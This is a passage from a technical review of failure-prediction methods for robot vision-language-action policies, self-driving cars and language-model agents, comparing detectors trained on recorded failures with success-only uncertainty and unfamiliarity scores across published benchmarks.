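| Least likely token | No | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |

The two versions of SAFE average 0.77 and 0.78. Four scores based on token probabilities average 0.54 to 0.62 over the two benchmarks where they apply. STAC-Single has the best average among methods not trained on failures, 0.74, but that average covers only three benchmarks. On those three, SAFE averages 0.79 to 0.80, a lead of 0.05 to 0.06.

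The nearest-neighbour score also averages 0.74, but it is calculated as a hidden state's distance to stored successes minus its distance to stored failures. Like all the distance and novelty baselines in the study, it used failure records, so its result shows how well a simpler method can use those records rather than how well unfamiliarity predicts failure.

Scores computed from several sampled plans, which require no recorded failures, beat SAFE on unseen tasks in two of the four benchmarks. STAC led by 0.01 for π0-FAST, and the variation among sampled gripper commands led by 0.02 for π0 in LIBERO. Both leads are much smaller than the variation between random choices of unseen tasks, so the results are effectively ties. STAC was no better than guessing for π0 in LIBERO, and an engineer without labelled rollouts could not tell which score suits a given robot. Sampling ten plans also made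 planning 1.5 times slower for π0 and 2.2 times slower for π0-FAST.

Failure records helped on the real robot too, but mainly on the tasks they came from. SAFE-MLP, trained on records from ten tasks, had an AUROC of 0.87 on those tasks but only 0.64 on the three unseen ones, which is too low for reliable warnings. The best method that didn't use failure records scored 0.54 on the unseen tasks, and STAC-Single scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common.

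The false-alarm limit did not hold reliably on unseen tasks either. SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in two of the five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

Some of the early warnings probably reflect how hard the task or the starting scene is. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP predicted 40 percent of failures after the first time step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. Such warnings could help a robot decline a task, but they are weak evidence that the predictor detects mistakes in progress.

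### The cost argument

Xu and colleagues base their case for success-only methods partly on the effort of collecting failure data. The project they cite collected 2,000 trajectories in about two hours, or under four seconds each, using a robot that reset the scene itself after each attempt. Longer tasks, or tasks that a person must reset, would take far more time.

The extra robot time needed to collect failures depends on how often the robot fails. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time, collecting 30 successes takes about 100 attempts, which also produce 70 failures. A success-only method then saves the work of learning from failures but no robot time. If the robot succeeds 98 percent of the time, collecting 30 failures takes about 1,500 attempts. *SAFE* left out one simulated task, picking up a can, because the robot succeeded 98 percent of the time. The argument that failures are too hard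 to collect is therefore strongest for reliable robots and dangerous tasks, and weakest for a VLA that has just been given an unfamiliar task.

### FAIL-Detect: unfamiliar observations

FAIL-Detect, the method that Xu and colleagues built, trains only on successful runs. Its most consistent score comes from a flow model, a network trained to transform observations from those runs gradually into Gaussian noise. The score is the transformed observation's squared distance from the centre of the noise distribution, and it tends to be higher for unfamiliar observations.

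The researchers tested four simulated tasks, including placing a square on a peg and passing an object between two arms. In half of the tests, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. On a real two-armed robot, they tested folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They made folding harder by having a person pull the towel away after the first fold, or by starting with the towel crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula.

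Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These averages use whichever of FAIL-Detect's scores did best in each test, so no single score achieved them. An engineer would have to choose one score in advance and would probably do somewhat worse. The real tests had only 50 rollouts, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

The flow-based score still did better overall than the two older success-only detectors. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC with 256 sampled plans.

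Changed conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. When thresholds were set under ordinary conditions, most methods did worse on the crumpled towel and the new towel colour, and some flagged nearly every rollout. Successful rollouts in these conditions were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores. Thresholds set from successes in each new condition worked better, but collecting those successes takes new robot runs, which reduces the saving the method was meant to provide.

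### FIPER: two warnings at once

Römer and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble. Their system, FIPER, uses a pair of networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so FIPER uses the copying error as the unfamiliarity score.

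The second sign is the entropy of the robot's sampled plans. FIPER divides the possible hand positions into bins and measures how widely the plans spread across the bins. Entropy is high when the plans scatter everywhere, but low when they form two tight groups, even groups that are far apart, as when the robot may pass an obstacle on either side. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

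The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). The researchers changed object sizes and starting positions to cause failures. They fitted and calibrated FIPER on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.66 on the sorting task to 0.96 on the chair task. FAIL-Detect's flow-based score averaged 0.69 and STAC averaged 0.68. FIPER's entropy score alone averaged 0.74, so adding the unfamiliarity score raised the average by only 0.04.

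Requiring both signs mattered a good deal:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores exceed their thresholds | 91% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Either score exceeds its threshold | 100% | 5% | 0.53 |

Even with both signs required, 35 percent of successful rollouts set off an alarm, although the researchers aimed for 1 to 10 percent. The threshold used here does not have the conformal guarantee, and the tests included changed conditions that no such guarantee covers. A threshold with the guarantee had the same balanced accuracy, raising no alarm on 84 percent of successes but catching only 72 percent of failures, and its alarms came later. The researchers also chose the type of threshold and the length of the recent period based on results across these tasks, which probably inflates the results of every method they compared.

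### VLA-FAIL: either warning is enough

FIPER's tests used policies trained for a single task. Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL for large VLAs, which are often too slow to sample many plans in each cycle. Its first score is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's current hidden state and those from its training demonstrations. Many VLAs start each plan from random noise, which also changes the hidden state, so VLA-FAIL always uses the same noise when it measures the distance.

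The second score is the disagreement between overlapping plans divided by the arm's speed, because a small disagreement matters more during slow, precise work. This is averaged over time, since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. Either score can trigger the alarm.

The tests used two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy. They also included LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes such as new camera positions to the LIBERO tasks. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six real tasks:

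| VLA | Plan entropy, 32 plans | STAC, 32 plans | Disagreement between plans | Distance from training data | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| π0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

On average, the disagreement score alone separated failures from successes as well as the combination did on X-VLA, and better on π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination performs well on nearly all tasks, but the averages give little reason to use both scores if separating failures from successes is the only aim. The evidence for the combination is stronger on timing. For X-VLA in LIBERO-Plus, the area under the curve of detection time against precision was 0.18 for the combination and 0.27 for disagreement alone, where lower is better. VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning cycle.

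Comparing the success-only results with SAFE's AUROCs can't show whether training on failures helps. Xu and colleagues, like Römer and colleagues, report accuracy at particular thresholds, for detectors calibrated on the task they are tested on. The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how often the robot fails. Seligmann and colleagues discuss SAFE but did not test it on the same rollouts.

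### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar scenes

Several of these detectors assume that a robot is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar situation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this is true. It compared unfamiliarity scores with ensemble disagreement and entropy, but did not use a failure predictor.

Their score compares a new hidden state z with those from the training demonstrations. With a single demonstration z_1, it would be

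u(z) = 1 − k(z, z_1)² / (1 + λ)

Here k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.001, a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. The full version, called kernel variance, uses all the demonstrations but no information about whether the robot has succeeded or failed in similar situations.

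The researchers tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Its training data initially covered three tasks, and it succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of attempts at those three and almost never at the other seven. The researchers then added randomly chosen demonstrations over ten rounds. Across the two stages, the average rank correlation between a task's familiarity score and its success rate was 0.77 for the better version of the score. Counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82.

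The score was much weaker at predicting which starting positions within a task would lead to failure. After the ten rounds, the best version had an AUROC of 0.61 (95 percent interval 0.56 to 0.66), and the best ensemble score reached 0.55. A robot can therefore fail from a familiar position or succeed from an unfamiliar one, even when unfamiliar tasks are much harder overall.

Chance explains part of this weakness. About 44 percent of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated attempts from the same starting position, and no score computed before the robot moves can predict that variation. The scores in this experiment used only the first observation, whereas detectors such as FIPER monitor the attempt as it happens and can respond when it starts to go wrong.

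Keller and colleagues also ran a small test of recorded outcomes. They used each score to choose which starting positions within a task to hand over to a stronger VLA. On a scale where random choice gives 0 and the best possible choice gives 1, the best unfamiliarity score reached 0.11. Ranking the positions by the result of one earlier attempt by each VLA reached 0.27. But this ranking requires attempts from exactly the same positions, so it does not show that a predictor could apply those results to new positions.

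### ActProbe: failures with simpler inputs

The hidden states that SAFE uses also contain information about the scene, which may explain why its performance falls on new tasks. Huang and colleagues' failure predictor, ActProbe, instead uses two numbers computed from the robot's planned movements. The first is the mean squared difference between overlapping plans, as in the example of the robot that turns back. The second is the overall size of the planned movements, which is useful because large corrections often precede a failure.

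A small recurrent network receives these two numbers and the elapsed time in each cycle. It also receives a numerical representation of the task description at the start. It has about 24,000 adjustable weights and trains on failed and successful rollouts, with 50 rollouts per task in the main tests. Besides LIBERO, the tests used RoboCasa, a simulator of kitchen tasks, and a VLA called GR00T. The table gives AUROC on unseen tasks, using only the first quarter of each rollout:

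| VLA and simulator | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | STAC-Single | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.652 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.679 | 0.559 | – | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.738 | 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.710 | 0.731 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

ActProbe beats both versions of SAFE in every row, leading SAFE-MLP by 0.09 on average. STAC-Single, which uses no failures, also beats SAFE in two of the three settings where it applies. Across those three, ActProbe averages 0.74, STAC-Single 0.68 and SAFE-MLP 0.64. Training on recorded failures therefore gave no advantage over measuring plan disagreement when the predictor was given hidden states, but a predictor given the plans themselves did better than disagreement alone.

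Tests on π0.5 in RoboCasa make it less clear that the failures caused this improvement. On unseen tasks, disagreement among resampled plans had an AUROC of 0.684 without any training. Adding a small trained network left it almost unchanged, at 0.682. The full ActProbe reached 0.721, but it also uses a memory, the elapsed time and the task description. Huang and colleagues' reproduction of FIPER, which learns only from successes, reached 0.710. On seen tasks, ActProbe scored 0.697 and FIPER 0.670. FIPER has to sample many plans, so ActProbe's clearest advantage here may be its speed.

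The task description helps ActProbe considerably. On coffee-making tasks, its AUROC was 0.823 with the correct description, 0.628 without one and 0.400 with a description from a different category. SAFE-MLP reached 0.774 on the same tasks. The descriptions may indicate which movements are normal for a task, or which tasks tend to fail.

Huang and colleagues also tested the detectors on a real humanoid robot, although they had trained ActProbe only on a simulated arm. The robot tried 12 times to pick up a yellow pear and 12 times to pick up a milk carton. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm for a failed attempt or raised none for a successful one. ActProbe was correct on 6 pear attempts and 5 carton attempts, SAFE-MLP on 2 and 3, and STAC-Single on 0 and 1. ActProbe did best, but its total of 11 out of 24 is no better than tossing a coin, which would average 12. STAC-Single was wrong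 so often, on 23 of 24 attempts, that an unsuitable threshold is a likely cause.

### A monitor trained on a few real failures

Ahmed and colleagues looked for internal features that can also explain a failure. Their system, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Many of these numbers each track one recognisable fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next". MIND keeps a number's label only if the label also fits rollouts that were not used to choose it.

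The monitor records whether each named feature is active, how long it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. Logistic regression combines these records into a risk score. The score is a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution to an alarm is easy to see. An alarm might show, for example, that the robot decided to close its gripper before it detected that the bowl was within reach. Unlike SAFE, MIND does not train on the part of a failed rollout before the failure began, so the monitor does not learn to treat normal behaviour as a sign of failure.

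In simulated tests with π0.5, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the full hidden state. Both learned from failures, so this comparison of features does not show whether failure records are worth collecting.

The real-robot tests were much smaller, with 11 to 14 failures per task. The two tasks were putting a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, and stacking cups. The researchers tested each attempt with a monitor fitted to all the other attempts. The main version of MIND had AUROCs of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task, and both intervals included chance (0.5). The best of the versions they had specified in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70.

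On the stove task, this version caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm among the 8 successes. An AUROC of 0.84 from only 19 attempts has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.00 by the Hanley and McNeil formula. The true AUROC could therefore be nearly perfect or little better than SAFE's on unseen real tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results on real robots mainly to the operator stopping each failing robot about two seconds after it went wrong. As a result, only 9 to 14 percent of the images from a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66 percent for OpenVLA in simulation. On the cup task, the best monitor caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first, because the first-cup attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned to recognise. The researchers argue that more attempts of the same kind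 would not solve this, and they plan to record failures at full length. That would provide more evidence of each failure, but the operator would have to let the robot continue after something had gone wrong.

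## Driving records and human takeovers

A safety driver in a test car, like the operator of a test robot, usually steps in before a failure is complete. But the intervention is itself a record, and collecting it takes little extra work because test drives need a person at the wheel anyway. Some researchers have drawn failure records from driving by comparing a driving model's choices with a human's on a recorded drive. Others have logged the moments when a person or the car's own safety system ended automated driving.

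### Departures from the human driver

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, took the first approach. Their driving model received four camera frames and the human driver's speed and steering over the previous second. It output a steering-wheel angle Â and a speed Ŝ for the present moment. A failure was a large enough departure from the human's own angle A or speed S:

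failure if |A − Â| ≥ T_a or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_s

The predictor, a second network of the same design, learned to predict whether such a departure would happen within the next two seconds. Hecker and colleagues used three definitions of failure, ranging from strict (5 degrees or 2 km/h) to loose (10 degrees or 5 km/h).

They divided about 150,000 sequences recorded in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the model's errors in the second. In the third, they handed the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human driver and counted the failures that remained.

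Hecker and colleagues report the results as a gain in safety over handing control to the human at regular intervals. With 40 percent manual driving and the loose definition, the gain is 350 percent. Regular handovers already avoid about 40 percent of failures, so this can't be a gain in failures avoided. It presumably compares the failures that remain. If regular handovers leave 60 failures out of 100, a gain of 350 percent means that the predictor leaves 60 / 4.5, or about 13. On that reading, the predictor avoided these shares of failures:

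| Share of manual driving | Strict definition | Middle definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strict definition gave worse results because it counts small variations in human driving as failures. The limited number of scenes handed over may also contribute. If half of all scenes are failures, even a perfect predictor can avoid at most half of the failures by handing over a quarter of the scenes.

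The trained predictor also did better than an uncertainty score from Monte Carlo dropout, but the published table has figures only for the comparison with regular handovers.

The drives were recorded, so the driving model's mistakes had no effect on what came next. Every quarter of a second, it received the human's real speed and steering. If it had been controlling a car, it might have drifted out of its lane after a series of small errors, or recovered from a large one without harm. Many failures occurred at intersections, partly because the model had no information about the driver's route. Steering left where the human went straight on counted as a failure even if both choices were safe. The predictor could therefore do well by recognising intersections.

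### Takeovers from BMW's test cars

A group at the Technical University of Munich worked with BMW on records from cars driving themselves. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues used three months of test drives. In a journal paper the same year, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, they used 14 hours of driving selected from BMW's records and reported predicting failures seven seconds ahead with over 85 percent accuracy.

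The fullest account is a dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022). It uses six months of drives on city roads and highways near Munich, in all weather. Kuhn took 2,549 disengagements from these drives, the moments when automated driving ended and a person took control. Kuhn labeled the ten seconds before each disengagement as a failure, and an equal number of random ten-second stretches without one as successes.

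One predictor used only the car's speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration. Another used camera images, combined to show what had changed over the previous three seconds. For comparison, Kuhn adapted two published methods that use no failure records. One measures the difference between the car's steering angle and the angle a separate steering network chooses. The other trains five steering networks and measures how much their outputs differ.

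| Method | Trained on takeovers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a separate steering network | No | 0.578 | 56.6% |
| Disagreement among five steering networks | No | 0.635 | 63.1% |
| Car's motion | Yes | 0.846 | 78.2% |
| Camera images | Yes | 0.917 | 83.6% |

Kuhn then added a month of data and a third predictor, which used the car's planned route for the next three seconds and had an AUROC of 0.872. Averaging the outputs of all three predictors raised the AUROC to 0.956 and the accuracy to 89.1 percent. The combination still predicted over 86 percent of takeovers seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in less than 15 percent of successes.

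Half of the test sequences ended in a takeover, a far higher share than in normal driving. At a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, the warning would be on for about nine minutes of every uneventful hour. If the car needed one takeover an hour, the driver would get about nine minutes of false warnings for each necessary takeover.

A seven-second warning may also be too short for drivers who have not been watching the road. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which such drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control. The warning would work better with an attentive driver, or with a car that can switch to more cautious driving by itself.

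### Why the gap may be too large

The difference between 0.917 and 0.635 is weaker evidence for training on failure records than it looks, because the uncertainty score did not come from BMW's system. It measured disagreement among five networks that Kuhn trained to imitate the car's steering from camera images. That disagreement shows where steering is hard to predict from an image, which may have little to do with whether BMW's software was likely to fail.

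The other baseline had done much better on Tesla's Autopilot, where, according to Kuhn, it predicted disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 percent accuracy. Autopilot was then a highway-only system. In a city, a network that isn't given the route will often disagree with the car about where to turn, so a disagreement is a weaker sign of failure.

The study lacks a more relevant baseline, a warning based directly on conflict between the car's successive plans. Kuhn expected such conflict before a failure. In one example, the car repeatedly planned a lane change that it never made, until the safety driver took over. Robot researchers have used this kind of conflict as a warning without any training, but Kuhn trained networks on the plans. A network that received only the length and curvature of each plan had an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.872 for one that received the full plans, but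 neither figure shows how well the conflict alone would have worked.

The predictors may also have learned to recognize situations where takeovers happen, more than signs that the car is about to fail. On average, the cars drove much more slowly before takeovers than in the random successes. The motion predictor relied on this difference in speed, and it typically misclassified slow successes and fast failures. The image predictor caught over 82 percent of takeovers seven seconds ahead, about a second before the cars typically began to brake harder. Kuhn and colleagues say it detects generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections.

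Knowing which places are difficult is useful, but a driver who is warned at every crowded intersection can't tell from the warnings which crossing will go wrong. Comparing each takeover with uneventful passes through the same place would show whether the predictor can make that distinction. Kuhn split the sequences into training, validation and test sets but doesn't describe separating them by road, so the training and test sets may have included the same intersections.

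### What a takeover records

In the BMW records, drivers took over either because the car signaled for them to or because they chose to for safety reasons, according to the university's announcement, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*.

In the first case, the label comes from the car's monitoring. Kuhn says that such systems may switch off when another vehicle is too close, when a sensor works poorly, or when confidence in a detected object is too low. A predictor trained on these events learns to predict the car's alarm, which may be just an uncertainty score crossing a threshold. This can still give the driver more time, but it doesn't reveal failures that the monitoring misses.

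Takeovers that the driver chooses are more informative, because the car would have kept driving. Kuhn considers them more critical to safety and suggests predicting them separately in future work. The published results pool both kinds, so the accuracy for each kind is unknown.

Even when a driver chooses to take over, the takeover is only indirect evidence of a fault. Kuhn notes that not every takeover prevented a crash. The driver may have been cautious or uncomfortable, and no one can observe what the car would have done next. Drivers also miss faults, especially as their attention declines on long drives. A missed fault that causes no crash is recorded as a success.

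Differences in when drivers take over can have a large effect on a predictor. Suppose a car passes an intersection 1,000 times and would handle 20 of the passes badly on its own. A cautious driver takes over 100 times, including on 18 of the 20 bad passes. Another driver takes over only 20 times, including on 15 of the bad passes. A predictor that flagged exactly the 20 bad passes would have an AUROC of 0.59 by the cautious driver's labels and 0.87 by the other's. Estimating the average risk from the cautious driver's takeovers would also give 10 percent, when the true figure is 2 percent.

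A company's rules can have the same effect. If one company tells its drivers to take over near every school and another tells them to wait until the car makes a mistake, a takeover means something different in each company's records. A predictor trained on the first company's records would learn to recognise schools, and testing it on that company's other records would not reveal the problem.

The timing of the label is uncertain too. A takeover marks when the driver acted, which may be several seconds after the car's mistake or before any mistake. A warning "seven seconds in advance" therefore comes seven seconds before the driver reacts, and the fault may have begun earlier.

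### Errors in reading the road

Kuhn also tested failure prediction on one part of a driving system, with clearer labels and a fairer uncertainty baseline. The base system was a network that assigns each pixel of a road image to a class such as car, pedestrian or pavement. People had labelled the images by hand, so each prediction could be marked right or wrong. The network classified 94.0 percent of test pixels correctly.

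Kuhn trained the network on about 16,000 images and recorded its errors on another 16,000. The failure predictor reused the network's internal features and learned to mark the pixels the network would get wrong. The dropout method ran the same network ten times, and the ensemble combined that network with four others. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. Guessing would score about 0.06 for all pixels together.

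| Pixels | Dropout | Ensemble | Trained predictor | Trained predictor with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.373 | 0.408 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| Cars | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Bicycles | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| Pedestrians | 0.576 | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.608 |
| Obstacles and rubbish | 0.806 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.776 |

Here the predictor trained on recorded errors beat the ensemble by 0.03, far less than in the takeover tests. Averaging their scores added another 0.04, so the two methods evidently caught partly different errors. In Kuhn's examples, dropout mostly marked the edges of objects, while the trained predictor marked whole misread patches.

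The ensemble outperformed the predictor on pedestrians and obstacles. Kuhn notes that uncertainty methods did better on rare classes, where the predictor had few recorded errors to learn from. This weakness of the predictor matters in a car because rare objects can be dangerous.

The comparison slightly favours the trained predictor in one respect, because the predictor needed 16,000 labelled images that the base network did not train on. A team that relied on uncertainty could have trained the network and the ensemble on all 32,000 images, which might have prevented some of the errors. However, the predictor adds only part of a network to the computation, while the ensemble runs five complete networks.

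### Driving off the road in a simulator

In a simulator, the car can fail without hurting anyone, so nobody has to intervene. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco used 265 failures in which a simulated car left the track. The steering network had trained only in sunshine, and some of the failures happened in rain, fog, snow or darkness. Others happened in sunshine, with a deliberate fault in the network.

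Grewal and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout with two earlier detectors. SelfOracle trains a network to compress and rebuild camera images from normal driving, then raises an alarm when the network rebuilds a new image poorly. ThirdEye maps the image regions that most influence the steering network and raises an alarm when a map is unusual. The table shows results averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before the car left the track.

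| Method | Failures caught | Precision | Failures caught three seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% |

Grewal and colleagues summarise the result as a 6 to 15 percent increase in failures caught. Those figures match the ensembles' lead in percentage points, while dropout led by 4 to 13 points. The ensembles had a larger advantage in avoiding false alarms. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

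*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reported that its detector could predict 98 percent of failures up to three seconds ahead. The later study's lower figure may be partly due to its test windows, which followed each simulation's actual frame rate instead of a fixed number of frames.

None of these methods was trained on failures, and each alarm threshold was set from scores in normal, sunny driving. The comparison therefore ranks uncertainty and unfamiliarity scores against each other, but does not show whether a predictor trained on some of the 265 failures would have beaten them. It would be useful to train one on failures in rain and fog, for example, and test it in snow or on a faulty network.

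The recorded failures also influenced the results because Grewal and colleagues tried 63 versions of dropout, 30 ensembles and five threshold settings, and reported the ones that scored best on the test failures. This selection probably matters more for dropout, which got worse at the stricter thresholds, than for the ensembles, which did well at all of them.

The uncertainty scores also seem to come from networks that were not driving. Grewal and colleagues reused simulated drives from an earlier study and had to train new steering networks to measure uncertainty. The ensemble of 50 caught 93 percent of the failures caused by faulty networks, although its own members did not have those faults. Its uncertainty may have risen because a car that was already leaving its lane had an unusual view of the road.

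BMW's records were a much harder test for disagreement among stand-in networks, which predicted takeovers seven seconds ahead with 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. The tests differ in both warning time and type of failure. A network trained on a few sunny tracks can be expected to be uncertain in snow or at the edge of the road, whereas BMW's cars often needed help in ordinary city traffic, which was common in the stand-in networks' training data.

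Neither study compares a predictor trained on takeovers with the uncertainty of the system that was driving. Outsiders could not easily make this comparison, since Kuhn and colleagues found no public data on real takeovers in 2020. A company that logged its software's confidence before each takeover could do so from its existing records, preferably separating takeovers the driver chose from those the car requested.

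## Repeated runs of language-model agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands or calling tools and reading the results. It can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point, which a self-driving car at a crowded intersection can't do. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference, so a warning that distinguishes the failures from the successes has to use information from the run itself.

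*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, published in October 2026, uses repeated attempts to test whether predictors trained on agent failures detect failing runs or only hard tasks. In its example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A score could ignore the run and give every attempt its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

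The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so the score ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18, both runs are on the same task, so their scores tie. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 0.90, although the AUROC within either task is 0.50.

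The overall figure, called the pooled AUROC, splits into two parts:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and the same task. A_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on the rest. In the example, 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The share w shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With 250 tasks of each of these two kinds, only 4,500 of the 6.25 million pairs (0.07 percent) would come from the same task. Ranking all of those perfectly rather than at random would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. In the collections the researchers studied, over 99.93 percent of pairs compare different tasks or different models, so a pooled AUROC barely measures whether a predictor can separate two runs of one task.

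### What predictors see within a task

The researchers used three collections of recorded runs. SWE-agent has 80,036 programming runs by three Llama 3 models, SWE-rebench has 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder-480B, and LiveClawBench has 6,834 runs of assistant tasks by 17 models. The researchers trained predictors on features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions, and tested them on tasks not in the training data. They compared the predictors with an "oracle" that uses only the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task.

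| Collection | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Task oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-rebench | Task oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | First few turns | 0.732 to 0.752 | 0.498 to 0.542 |

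The oracle needs earlier attempts at the same task, which an engineer facing a new task doesn't have. A predictor that used only the text of the task and the name of the software project had a pooled AUROC of just 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Adding the first turns of the run raised the SWE-rebench figure to about 0.67, but didn't help tell apart successful and failed attempts at the same task. The start of a run therefore seems to reveal more about how hard the task is than about how the attempt will end. In robot benchmarks too, some warnings came before the robot could have made a visible mistake.

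On SWE-agent, the run so far helps predict the outcome, and it helps more as the run goes on. Among a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out cannot explain all of the growth. Dropout could still explain part of the growth in the table, since fewer than half of the runs reach 20 turns.

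Stronger models' failures were harder to predict. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because the collection has only about 59 same-task pairs per model, and chance alone could shift a typical model's figure by about 0.08. The much larger SWE-agent collection shows a smaller drop, from 0.636 for the smallest Llama model to 0.569 for the largest after ten turns.

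Hidden states were not much more informative. The researchers trained linear probes on two further models that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes could identify the software project and the length of the run so far almost perfectly, so the hidden states clearly held information about the task. For the second model, the sample was large enough to make a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, but not to rule out a weaker signal.

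Some published results are also inflated by information leakage. Testing a predictor "a quarter of the way through" a run requires the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. When the researchers reconstructed one such predictor, its pooled AUROC was 0.630 at the quarter point but 0.566 at a fixed turn where its input covered about as much of the run.

### A trained monitor and a success-only monitor

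The same study tested two released monitors on SWE-rebench, one from each family. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the trained monitor, which learns from the labelled runs of other agents. It uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) takes the success-only approach. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, token uncertainty and actions. It adds up its prediction errors, so a small but persistent deviation eventually sets off the alarm. The alarm threshold also comes from healthy runs.

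| Monitor | Stage of the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyEval (trained on failures) | Before the first step | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval (trained on failures) | After the first five steps or fewer | – | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| EarlyEval (trained on failures) | End | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor (successes only) | First 30 steps | 0.44 to 0.55 | – |
| Dubey's monitor (successes only) | Later | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

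The trained monitor has a clearly higher pooled AUROC, but most of that advantage is present before the agent acts. Late in the run, the two methods perform about equally well within tasks. This suggests that EarlyEval mainly learned from the failure records which tasks are hard.

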